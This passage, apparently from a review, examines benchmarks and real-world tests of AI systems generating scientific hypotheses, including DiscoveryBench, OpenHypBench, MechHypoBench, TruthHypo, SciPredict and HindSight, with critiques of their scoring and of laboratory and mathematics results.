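In *DiscoveryBench*, Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024) gave models tables of data instead of text. They started with real studies in fields such as sociology, economics and archaeology, and reran the published analyses to check that the data supported the conclusions. This took up to 90 hours for a single dataset and failed in about 30% of cases. Only three code repositories from 785 entries in a public research archive passed all their checks. They produced 264 tasks from more than 20 papers.

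To get more data, the team had a language model generate 903 further tasks. For each task, the model generates a topic, a hypothesis and the variables behind it, along with a formula for each variable that depends on others. A program then fills in the data table, adds random errors and irrelevant columns, and deletes some values. Only these artificial tasks have a planted mechanism. The 264 real ones are rediscovery tests in which the model being tested also gets the data.

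Majumder and colleagues describe every hypothesis by its context (where or for whom it holds), its variables, and the relationship between them. To make a task, they hide one of the three and ask for it. One task is to find how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, and the answer is that the effect is larger for women.

An LLM judge splits the reference and the model's answer into smaller claims and pairs up those with the same context. The match score is then:

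score = F1 for contexts × average over the pairs of (F1 for variables × relationship score)

The relationship score is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a vaguer claim that still covers the reference, and 0 for anything else. Suppose the reference contains two claims, one about barley in mid-field and one that longer lamplight and warmer nights make barley beside lit roads flower earlier. A model answers only that lamplight affects the flowering date of barley beside lit roads.

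- Contexts: one claim of one is right, and one of two is found, so F1 is 0.67.
- Variables: the model names two of the three and no wrong ones, so F1 is 0.80.
- Relationship: the claim is too vague, so it earns 50.

The score is 0.67 × 0.80 × 50, or about 27 out of 100. Multiplying the factors makes the measure strict. An average of 25 could equally come from many half-right answers or from perfect answers to a quarter of the tasks.

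In 2024, the best agent scored 24.5 on the real tasks, but it saw its score after each attempt and could try again, which no researcher can do. The best score without this feedback was 16.3. Llama-3 scored 11.5 when it guessed from the dataset's description alone, and between 11.5 and 13.5 when it could analyse the data.

Scores have risen since. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, March 2026) reported a score of 37.3 on 186 of the problems, when the best entry on Ai2's public leaderboard scored 33.7. According to Ai2, GPT-5.5 has since raised the top score in the leaderboard's data analysis category, which uses DiscoveryBench. Gliozzo and colleagues found that agents identified contexts and variables fairly well but had trouble with relationships, and did worst on questions where the variables were hidden.

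Another agent only read the tables and never ran analysis code. It did about as well as the others on five datasets, most of them small, including one with 13 rows, but it scored zero on three datasets with about 9,000 to 13,000 rows. DiscoveryBench therefore includes both problems that need statistics and problems that mostly need careful reading, and an average score does not separate them.

There are other reasons to be careful with the scores. According to *GenoMAS* (2025), many of the questions name the variables, and some give away the direction of the effect, so a guess that repeats the question can score highly. The same paper had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the reference answers with themselves, and it gave them 85 out of 100. The paper calls this well calibrated, but it means a perfect answer loses 15 points on average. According to *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), the score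 measures only agreement with the reference and doesn't verify the analysis behind an answer. The test answers are also public now, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### OpenHypBench: testing claims by intervention

DiscoveryBench gives a model a question that indicates where to look. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), by a team from Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark without such questions. The model gets a large table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves a shop for good, and has to find as many causes of that outcome as it can. It isn't told which columns matter or how many causes there are. The 15 tables each have 53 to 65 columns and one to ten million rows, and together they contain 351 planted mechanisms.

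The team took the column names and the spread of values in each column from public datasets on subjects such as shopping, health and household finance. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed plausible mechanisms, and the team kept those it could express precisely. It then combined the mechanisms for each table into a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes plus random variation. A program uses the equations to generate the rows. Some columns are decoys that rise and fall with a real cause but have no effect of their own.

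In the paper's example of a complete hypothesis, customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The hypothesis has a variable (days since the last purchase), a form (a threshold at 47), a direction (up), a population (all customers) and a size (0.06).

To test such a claim, the evaluator changes the data-generating process. It simulates 60,000 pairs of cases, setting the time since the last purchase below 47 days in one case of each pair and above 47 days in the other. It then uses the equations to recompute every variable that depends on this one and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose 15.0% of customers leave when the time is below 47 days and 21.3% leave when it is above. The measured effect is then 0.063, which matches the direction in the hypothesis.

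The claimed size must be within 10% of the measured size. Here the claim is 0.06 and the measurement is 0.063, a difference of 4.8%, so the claim passes. A claim of 0.06 passes whenever the true effect is between 0.055 and 0.067. If the two halves of each pair share the same random draws, chance would move the measurement by only about 0.001, which is seldom enough to change whether a claim passes.

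Estimating the effect directly from the table would often give a wrong answer. For example, slow delivery might both lengthen the time between purchases and drive customers away. In the table, customers above the threshold might then leave at a rate 11 percentage points higher, although the longer time between purchases adds only six. A model that reported 0.11 would fail. The intervention removes the influence of delivery because it sets the time between purchases directly, as a good experiment would.

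Like the programs in SDE's simulated projects, the evaluator can test any proposal this way, even one that isn't on the planted list. Suppose that a customer's distance from the warehouse lengthens delivery times, and that the planted list includes delivery time but not distance. A model that proposes distance, with the right effect, has found a real cause and earns credit for precision, because every distinct proposal that passes the test counts as right. Only recall depends on the planted list, and Claude Opus 4.8 makes the final decision on whether a proposal matches one of the planted mechanisms.

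The team compared its own agent, HypAgent, with eight other methods. All the methods that used a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| AutoDiscovery, which searches for surprising results | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The model alone, with 1,000 rows and no code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
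| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and code | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Ranking columns by correlation, without a language model | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

HypAgent has an advantage because it avoids finding the same strong effect repeatedly. After it accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts what that hypothesis explains from the outcome and searches what is left. The same team built the benchmark and the winning agent, so other teams may well narrow the gap.

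HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms. In 53 of these cases it never found the relevant variable. In the other 119 (69%) it found the variable but described the wrong form, such as a steady rise where there was a threshold (87 cases), or got the size wrong (32 cases). Across the methods, thresholds and effects limited to one group of people were hard, as were cases where the trend in the whole table runs opposite to the trend within each group (Simpson's paradox). Effects of a ratio or product of two columns were the easiest.

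The score for the model without code is suspiciously high. It saw only 1,000 rows and some summaries and had no tools for calculation, yet it recovered a third of the mechanisms. A sample of 1,000 customers is too small to measure a six-point effect to within 10%, or 0.6 points, because chance alone would move the estimate by about two points. The model was probably guessing well, since Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed the mechanisms and their expected sizes under instructions to keep them plausible, and the tested model came from the same company. The team left tests with other companies' models for later and, unlike Liu and colleagues, didn't reverse any mechanisms.

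The team could also change one setting at a time. HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with ten million, and fell from 0.61 with 50 columns to 0.45 with 100. It also rose from 0.47 with five planted mechanisms to about 0.63 with 50, perhaps because a proposal is more likely to be right when a table contains more causes.

### MechHypoBench: published mechanisms and real measurements

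A threshold at 47 days describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, wanted models to explain how an effect comes about. For example, a chemical reaction might slow down over time because molecules gradually block the surface of the catalyst. Their benchmark, MechHypoBench, has 300 tasks based on 244 papers in 14 scientific fields and 150 real datasets.

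Xie and colleagues turn each paper's mechanism into a set of processes with equations. They pair it with a real dataset from another source and label the dataset's variables by role: the factor under study, its surroundings, earlier exposure, or the stage of the process. A program uses the equations to compute the outcome from these real values, then adds some noise. The measurements therefore keep the gaps, groupings and uneven sampling of real data, while the researchers know exactly what produced the outcome. The task descriptions avoid the paper's own vocabulary, so a model can't recognise the study or use what it knows about catalysts.

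An agent analyses part of the data and writes its explanation in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues then ask what the explanation implies about comparisons they have held back, each between two conditions that differ in one respect. For example, they might ask whether raising the concentration increases the yield, reduces it or leaves it unchanged when the catalyst has already had a long exposure. They don't compare the agent's text with the paper's, because two correct explanations can use different words.

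Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answers these questions. It sees only the hypothesis and the descriptions of the comparisons, so it can't fill gaps in the explanation with patterns from the data. The agent that wrote the hypothesis doesn't answer for itself, since it might rely on findings that it never wrote down. For each comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra gives a probability to "increase", "decrease" and "no change". Xie and colleagues calculate two scores from these:

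agreement = share of comparisons where the most probable direction is the true one

log loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of comparisons and each p is the probability that GPT-5.6 Terra gave to the true direction. Suppose that, given a hypothesis, the model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the true directions of three comparisons, and that 0.8 and 0.5 are the highest for their comparisons. Agreement is 2/3, or 67%. The log loss is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.07, and most of it comes from the third comparison, where the model gave the true direction a probability of only 0.1. Assigning a third to each direction every time would give a log loss of 1.10, so any higher value is worse than treating all directions as equally likely.

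Xie and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by how much simple trends mislead. They fitted a basic model that treats each variable separately. They call a task easy if this model gets one to three of ten comparisons wrong, and hard if it gets six or more wrong.

| Hypothesis from | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Log loss, easy | Log loss, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
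| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 49.2% | 34.0% | 1.64 | 2.03 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 45.7% | 28.7% | 1.51 | 2.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| AutoDiscovery, using GPT-5.6 Sol (40 tasks) | 27.5% | 27.1% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
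| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.94 | 2.00 |

Codex and Claude Code are programs that let a model run code and work in multiple steps. The DeepSeek and GLM models scored lower in Codex than in Claude Code, or about the same. The research systems AI-Scientist-v2 and AutoDiscovery did not beat the same model working in Codex. On the 40 tasks that AutoDiscovery attempted, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 47.1% on the easy ones and 35.8% on the hard ones. Giving agents written guides to scientific methods made little difference.

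The true mechanism, stated in words, scores 88% on easy tasks and 83% on hard ones, which is the fairest ceiling for an agent that writes in words. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with the written guides, scored 64.9% and 50.8%, which is 23 and 32 points below that ceiling. They also point out that both control hypotheses score much lower than the true mechanism, which shows that the test can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

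The agents look less impressive when compared with the controls. Without a hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Terra was right only 17% of the time, probably because it answered "no change" and the outcome usually did change. If about 83% of the true answers are "increase" or "decrease", choosing between those two at random would be right about 42% of the time, which is roughly what the mismatched hypothesis scores. On the hard tasks, only the two best systems beat the mismatched hypothesis, and every system had a log loss above 1.10.

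The easy tasks are defined as those where the basic one-variable-at-a-time model gets 70% to 90% of the comparisons right, and no agent did as well on them. The agents may have missed plain trends in the data. When Xie and colleagues gave two agents ready-made summaries of how the outcome varied, agreement rose by ten points for both. Asking the agents to keep careful notes of their own findings added only about two points.

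Part of the gap comes from tasks that ended without a valid answer. Agents had 30 minutes per task, and between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks ended this way, depending on the configuration. Xie and colleagues scored these as if the agent had offered no hypothesis. An agent that missed 86 tasks and got 34% on the others would average 29%. Scores on only the tasks with valid answers would show how much of the gap comes from poor explanations.

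### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have done much better than other agents on a related test, *Unsatz* (November 2026). It covers 80 worlds in 20 domains and doesn't tell agents the form of the answer in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Rerunning these two agents changed the result on 22% of the worlds, so a single success or failure means little. GPT-6 Astra's lead is less likely to be luck, since it solved 12 worlds that Claude Fable 5.1 failed and failed only two that Claude Fable 5.1 solved.

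Agents still find the planted cause more easily than they get the rest of the investigation right. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests them on an artificial version of a biobank, which is a large collection of people's health and biological data. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found 64% of the planted causes, but scored 40 and 35 out of 100 for the whole investigation. Opus 5's small lead came mainly from defining the disease more carefully, which would not count in a score based only on the list of causes.

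### From artificial data to nature

Liu and colleagues warn that performance on their artificial tasks doesn't directly predict success at real discovery. They recommend using the tasks to diagnose particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise.

*DISCERN* (2026) scored agents' hypotheses about counterfactual and real worlds for faithfulness to the evidence, reasoning and valid novelty. In the counterfactual worlds, 25 of 63 hypotheses (40%) reached a set quality threshold, compared with 4 of 31 (13%) in the real ones. Part of the difference may come from the novelty score, which averaged 36.5 in the counterfactual worlds and 17.2 in the real ones, because it is easier to say something new about a world that nobody has studied. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the samples are small and the same models and worlds appear repeatedly.

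The deeper difficulty is that the makers of an artificial dataset decide in advance what could explain it. In OpenHypBench, the answer is always some combination of at most 65 columns and belongs to one of seven types of effect. Doubling the number of columns from 50 to 100 cut HypAgent's F1 by a quarter. In a real field, the number of possible explanations has no limit, and the right one, such as tractors packing down the soil, may not be in the data.

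Tests with planted mechanisms also can't measure how important a hypothesis is, because no one will treat a patient or breed a crop based on a planted effect, whatever its size. They can't show whether a hypothesis is new to science either, because the finding is true only of made-up data. OpenHypBench cautions against reading its mechanisms as facts about real customers or patients.

A poor score is more informative than a good one, up to a point. An agent that can't find a threshold planted in ten million clean rows is unlikely to find one in 300 messy rows, where there may be none. But Xie and colleagues removed the vocabulary that would let an agent use its scientific knowledge, and scientists depend heavily on theirs. An agent that does badly on disguised catalyst data may do better when it knows the data describe a catalyst.

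## Tests against results that came later

A planted rule is true only in the data made to contain it. To learn whether a model can propose something true about real fields or genes, someone has to check the proposal against nature, which can take years. Benchmark makers can avoid much of the wait with a time split. They pick a past date, give the model only what scientists knew before it, and score the model's claims by what scientists found afterwards.

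For the barley, researchers could set the split at the end of 2023, ask a model to propose causes for the early flowering, and check which causes field trials had confirmed or refuted by 2026. A time split can score any idea that somebody later tested, while a rediscovery test gives credit only for the idea in one hidden paper. As in rediscovery tests, the results must come after the model's knowledge cutoff.

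### TruthHypo: links that later papers reported

Xiong, Xie and colleagues, in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025), applied a time split to biomedicine. Their benchmark, TruthHypo, uses PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph that links chemicals, genes and diseases. Each link is a relation that appears in a paper, such as a chemical lowering the activity of a gene.

The team split these relations by date. Models could use those from papers published before 2023 and were tested on those from 2024 onwards. The team dropped every test pair that the older papers had already linked, along with relations that only one paper reported. Each of the 2,024 questions names a pair, and the model chooses between a positive relation, a negative relation and no relation.

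| Pair | Questions | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-4o from memory | GPT-4o with the older graph and papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 1,209 | 39.5% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Disease and gene | 268 | 38.8% | 54.9% | 62.3% |
| Gene and gene | 547 | 45.2% | 55.6% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o was the best of four models and clearly beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer, which scored 41.0%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 43.2% from memory and 39.6% with the extra material.

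Xiong and colleagues also scored whether a model noticed that a pair was linked, whatever the kind of link. These F1 scores were higher, mostly between 75% and 90%, and the team concluded that models can spot connections but often get their nature wrong. The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because two thirds of the pairs in every task have a link. A program that always answered "linked" would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 80%. When models answered from memory, none beat that by more than four points. GPT-4o did much better only when given the older graph and papers, reaching 89.7% on chemicals and genes.

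The later papers are also an imperfect answer key. "No relation" means only that the graph contains no direct relation, so a model that predicts a real but undiscovered link is marked wrong. The published procedure also removes pairs that papers had linked before 2023, but not pairs first linked during 2023, and some of those links may have been in the models' training data.

A second tool, KnowHD, detects reasoning that existing knowledge doesn't support. It splits a model's rationale into individual claims, searches the pre-2023 papers and graph for material on each one, and uses a language model to check whether that material fully supports the claim. The groundedness score is the share of claims that are fully supported.

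Better-grounded answers were more often right. With the graph and papers available, GPT-4o-mini answered 61.0% of the chemical and gene questions correctly, and 72.8% of those where its groundedness was above 80%. When it wrote five answers to each question, using KnowHD to pick the best grounded raised its average accuracy over all three tasks from 59.9% to 63.4%, while picking the most common answer raised it to 60.5%. Without the graph and papers, picking the most common answer was slightly more accurate than picking the best grounded.

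Xiong and colleagues then tried KnowHD on open-ended hypotheses. Two experts each compared the same 54 pairs of hypotheses, one well-grounded and one badly grounded, and judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true 59.3% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test that treats the 108 judgments as independent. But the experts judged the same pairs and agreed on 80% of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

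### Predicting the result of an experiment

TruthHypo gives the model the pair of names, so it tests prediction more than invention. Prediction is still useful to a laboratory with a hundred ideas and money for five experiments, and other benchmarks test it directly.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists wrote from experiments in papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model predicts the result without access to the web. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 28% require a number within an accepted range, and 32% require a written answer, which another model marks.

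Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and specialists answering in their own subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone, which have three or four options, would earn 10% to 13% overall, so the weakest models did little better than guessing. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

Specialists and models differed much more in judging which results were predictable. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time on results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, although Sehwag and colleagues found that they did better on questions the specialists had rated more predictable. A laboratory could use the specialists'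 forecasts to skip experiments with predictable results, but not the models' forecasts, because it wouldn't know which ones to trust.

Newer models have done better on machine learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, took eight past competitions from the website Kaggle and a program of middling quality for each. Three models proposed changes to the programs, made them and trained the altered versions, which gave 269 usable ideas with measured effects. Given the original program, the idea and the altered code, five models then predicted the new score. To combine the eight tasks, the team divided each change in score by that task's standard deviation.

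| Predictor | R² | Right direction | Slope of predicted on actual change | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² measures how closely predictions and outcomes move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first brings on average √R² times the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its first choice would bring on average 70% of the best idea's gain. Its R² varied from 0.94 on one task to 0.39 on another.

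Bansal and colleagues are wrong to conclude from the slopes below 1 in the fourth column that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. Any forecaster who can't foresee everything should have a slope below 1, because part of every large change is unpredictable. A forecaster whose predictions are right on average has a slope equal to R². Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49 and a steeper slope. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is more useful for deciding what to run. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averages about 0.8. The models therefore overestimate improvements somewhat, as language models did in earlier work on social science experiments that Bansal and colleagues cite.

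The R² values may also be higher than they would be in ordinary research. In half of the cases, the team prompted the models to make the score worse so that outcomes would vary widely, which makes them easier to predict than the outcomes of ideas all meant to help. The models may also have learned what works in Kaggle competitions, since these are public.

### HindSight: scoring ideas by later citations

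The prediction tests use ideas or experiments that have a clear result. For open research ideas, *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later papers to evaluate them. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 ideas after retrieving earlier papers and another 100 from a topic name alone. A program then compared the text of each idea with 27,589 AI papers from the 30 months after the split date of June 2023, and counted a match if the idea was close enough to a paper.

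Each matched paper *p* gets an impact score:

impact(p) = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a top conference published it

An idea's score is the highest impact among its matches, or zero if it has none. Suppose an idea matches two papers. One appeared at a top conference and has 2% of the citations of the most cited paper, so it scores 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.41. The other appeared elsewhere and has 30% of the top citation count, so it scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the idea gets the higher score, 0.41.

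Ideas written with retrieved papers averaged 0.297 on HindSight and the others 0.119. An LLM judge gave the two groups almost the same overall marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those that the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a rank correlation of −0.29. Jiang infers that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but HindSight would also penalise ideas that really were unusual, because it rewards closeness to papers people went on to write. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias.

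The design has a more basic fault. Jiang chose a model whose training data runs to December 2023, six months past the split date, and describes those six months as a safety margin. This makes the test less safe, because the model could have read papers from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict.

Citations also add very little to the score. The median idea in the better group scored 0.403, which almost certainly means a match at a top conference, worth 0.4, and a citation count of about 0.5% of the maximum. In practice, HindSight mostly measures whether a similar paper appeared at a top conference. The standard for similarity is also loose. Ideas written with retrieval matched nine papers each on average, which suggests that the matches reflect shared topics more than shared claims.

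Even with a better formula, citations would still measure attention rather than correctness. Researchers cite papers they use, but also papers they dispute or mention only as background. A false claim about a widely studied drug may collect hundreds of citations before anyone refutes it, while a correct claim about barley may collect only a few. Citations also accumulate over time, so in a pool of papers from 2023 to 2025, an idea that anticipates an early paper has an advantage over one that anticipates a late paper. An idea that nobody pursued scores zero, even if it was right.

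### Co-Scientist's laboratory results

Of these four tests, only the one on machine learning involved new experiments on models' own ideas, and those experiments ran entirely on computers. Laboratories have run several tests of ideas from Google's Co-Scientist. The best controlled is the liver test at Stanford, where two of the three drugs Co-Scientist suggested blocked scarring and neither of the two the expert chose did.

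Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists narrowed the system's long list, and a laboratory tested five drugs that already had some supporting evidence. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. Of three further compounds with no earlier link to the disease, one, KIRA6, also reduced the cells' survival.

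Together with the liver drugs, that makes six successes in eleven tests. The rate looks high for drug research, but it is hard to interpret. People chose the eleven from a much longer list of the machine's proposals, so the rate reflects their judgment as well as the machine's. The leukaemia work did not include a comparison with drugs picked by specialists alone, and some of the successful drugs, such as binimetinib, were already cancer drugs. Cells in a dish are also much easier to kill than a cancer in a patient. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics said in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that researchers already knew the liver drugs reduced scarring.

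The most famous case comes from research by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London on stretches of bacterial DNA that spread using parts from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One kind makes its own protein shell but needs a phage's tail to get into a new cell. The team wanted to know how identical copies had ended up in unrelated species of bacteria. After years of work, they had found, but not yet published, that the shells can attach to tails from many different phages, and that each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different species. Co-Scientist received the question and some background, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

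*New Scientist* then pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take phage tails, and that the system had received it. Penadés replied that all the pieces were public but separate, and that the system had put them together. The researchers had assumed that the elements could use only tails from phages in the same cell, and learned otherwise only through experiments.

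The system could not have copied the finished answer, but it had much less left to work out than the early headlines suggested. The missing step was to drop an assumption, which a model might do through insight or because it never noticed the assumption. Researchers could measure how hard the step was by giving the same question and papers to phage specialists from other laboratories and counting how many reached the same answer. Without that comparison, the case shows only that the system can complete an argument when it is given the parts, which is still useful.

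### Two announcements from Anthropic

Laboratory tests are easier to interpret when the tester reports how many attempts failed, as Anthropic does in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026). Claude models used existing specialist software to design small proteins meant to stick to particular targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets, but none of the 90 designs for the other target, a bacterial protein, was confirmed to bind. Like the candidates in SDE's simulated projects, each design is a hypothesis only in a narrow sense, and people chose the targets.

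The company's next announcement was closer to open discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), dated September 23, introduced a new biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. About 950 Claude agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours, looking for unusual relatives of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

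One of the best candidates was a family of reverse transcriptases in very large phages, next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed the repeats by looking directly at the sequence. They also found that the repeats are highly active and appear as separate units while the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. They suggest that the enzyme may work with a set of different RNAs.

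Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real work is finding out what it does. Nobody yet knows what this cluster does. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) accepts that its usefulness is unclear but considers the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone.

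The objection is fair if the question is how well Claude forms hypotheses. The agents found an anomaly, which in Peirce's account is where a hypothesis starts. The hypothesis itself is the suggestion about a set of different RNAs, and the expression data are compatible with it but don't test it. However, nearly every benchmark leaves out the skill of noticing what deserves an explanation, and a person could not search 1.9 billion protein clusters for anomalies by eye.

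Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had already found this pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

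If Mestre's team did find the pattern first and independently, the agents' finding is more likely to be right and less likely to be new. An unpublished result from another laboratory would normally be an excellent answer key, because it could not be in the training data. That is less certain when scientists discuss their unpublished work with a chatbot. Benchmark makers can't detect this kind of leak from publication dates, so they would need the developer's records.

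### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

The August post also notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results quickly, and mathematics is the clearest example. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof settles the question the day it appears, without lab experiments or competing interpretations of data.

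In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was about 9%, counting partial progress. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. Human readers have to judge the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, *Retraction Watch* reported.

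Because the model was tested on a list of 4,000 problems, readers can see how often it failed as well as how often it succeeded, and another company could run its own model on the same list. But the success rate depends on the list, since easier problems would raise it, and "solutions or progress" combines finished proofs with partial results. Among the laboratory results in this section, only the protein designs have a total as clear.

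The run also doesn't test whether a model can propose hypotheses, which is what a hypothesis benchmark is meant to measure. Mathematicians had already stated the problems and decided they were worth solving. The nearest mathematical equivalent of proposing a hypothesis is proposing a conjecture, and Lean can check a proof but not whether the statement was worth proving. A test of this ability would have the model write its own conjectures, record them all, and try to prove or refute each one, with mathematicians judging which of them mattered.

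Failure on the other 3,600 or so problems also isn't evidence against the statements, because a conjecture may be true but too hard for the model to prove. The problem is worse in biology, where a failed experiment seems to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

### What a success or a failure is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that warm nights make barley more sensitive to lamplight. A trial would detect the effect 60% of the time if it is real, and would wrongly report it 5% of the time if it isn't. If the trial finds the effect, the probability that the idea is right rises to

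0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.84

If the trial finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.15

The idea is now half as probable as it was, but it remains plausible. The plots may have been too small, or the spring too cool, so if a benchmark marks the idea "wrong" after one trial, that mark partly reflects the trial. Even if the idea is false, it may have been a good one to test given what people knew beforehand, because bold ideas should fail most of the time.

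Judging how good a system's hypotheses are takes many tests. Telling a system whose ideas succeed 30% of the time from one whose ideas succeed 20% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, would require testing about 290 ideas from each. Co-Scientist's eleven drugs are far fewer than that, and at several weeks per test, few laboratories could reach that number. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of specialists' time turning finished experiments into questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question, and running the experiments would have cost far more.

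Waiting for later papers is cheaper, but a model's results tend to arrive after newer models have come out. HindSight needed 30 months of later papers, and by the time they existed, Llama-3.3 was outdated for generating hypotheses.

Selective reporting weakens success stories the most. If a company tests twenty worthless ideas, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Announcing that one success would look the same as announcing a real discovery. People also learn things from failures that they can't learn from reading a proposal. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language technology ideas in which machine-written proposals looked less feasible than experts' proposals on paper, and the gap widened once people carried them out.

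Zitnik and her co-authors call the path from AI hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal", and suggest that the AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. Such a record would be most useful if, before the first experiment, the laboratory wrote down every proposal, the reason for choosing the ones to test, and a few choices by a human expert for comparison. The Stanford liver test included a human expert's choices, which is a large part of why its two successes out of three are worth reporting.

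## Ratings by working scientists

An experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true, but most hypotheses are never tested. Scientists judge which ideas are worth testing, and several research teams have asked specialists to judge machine-written ideas in the same way. Specialists can assess whether an idea is worth pursuing, which can't be done with an answer key, but they often disagree.

### Authors rate ideas about their own papers

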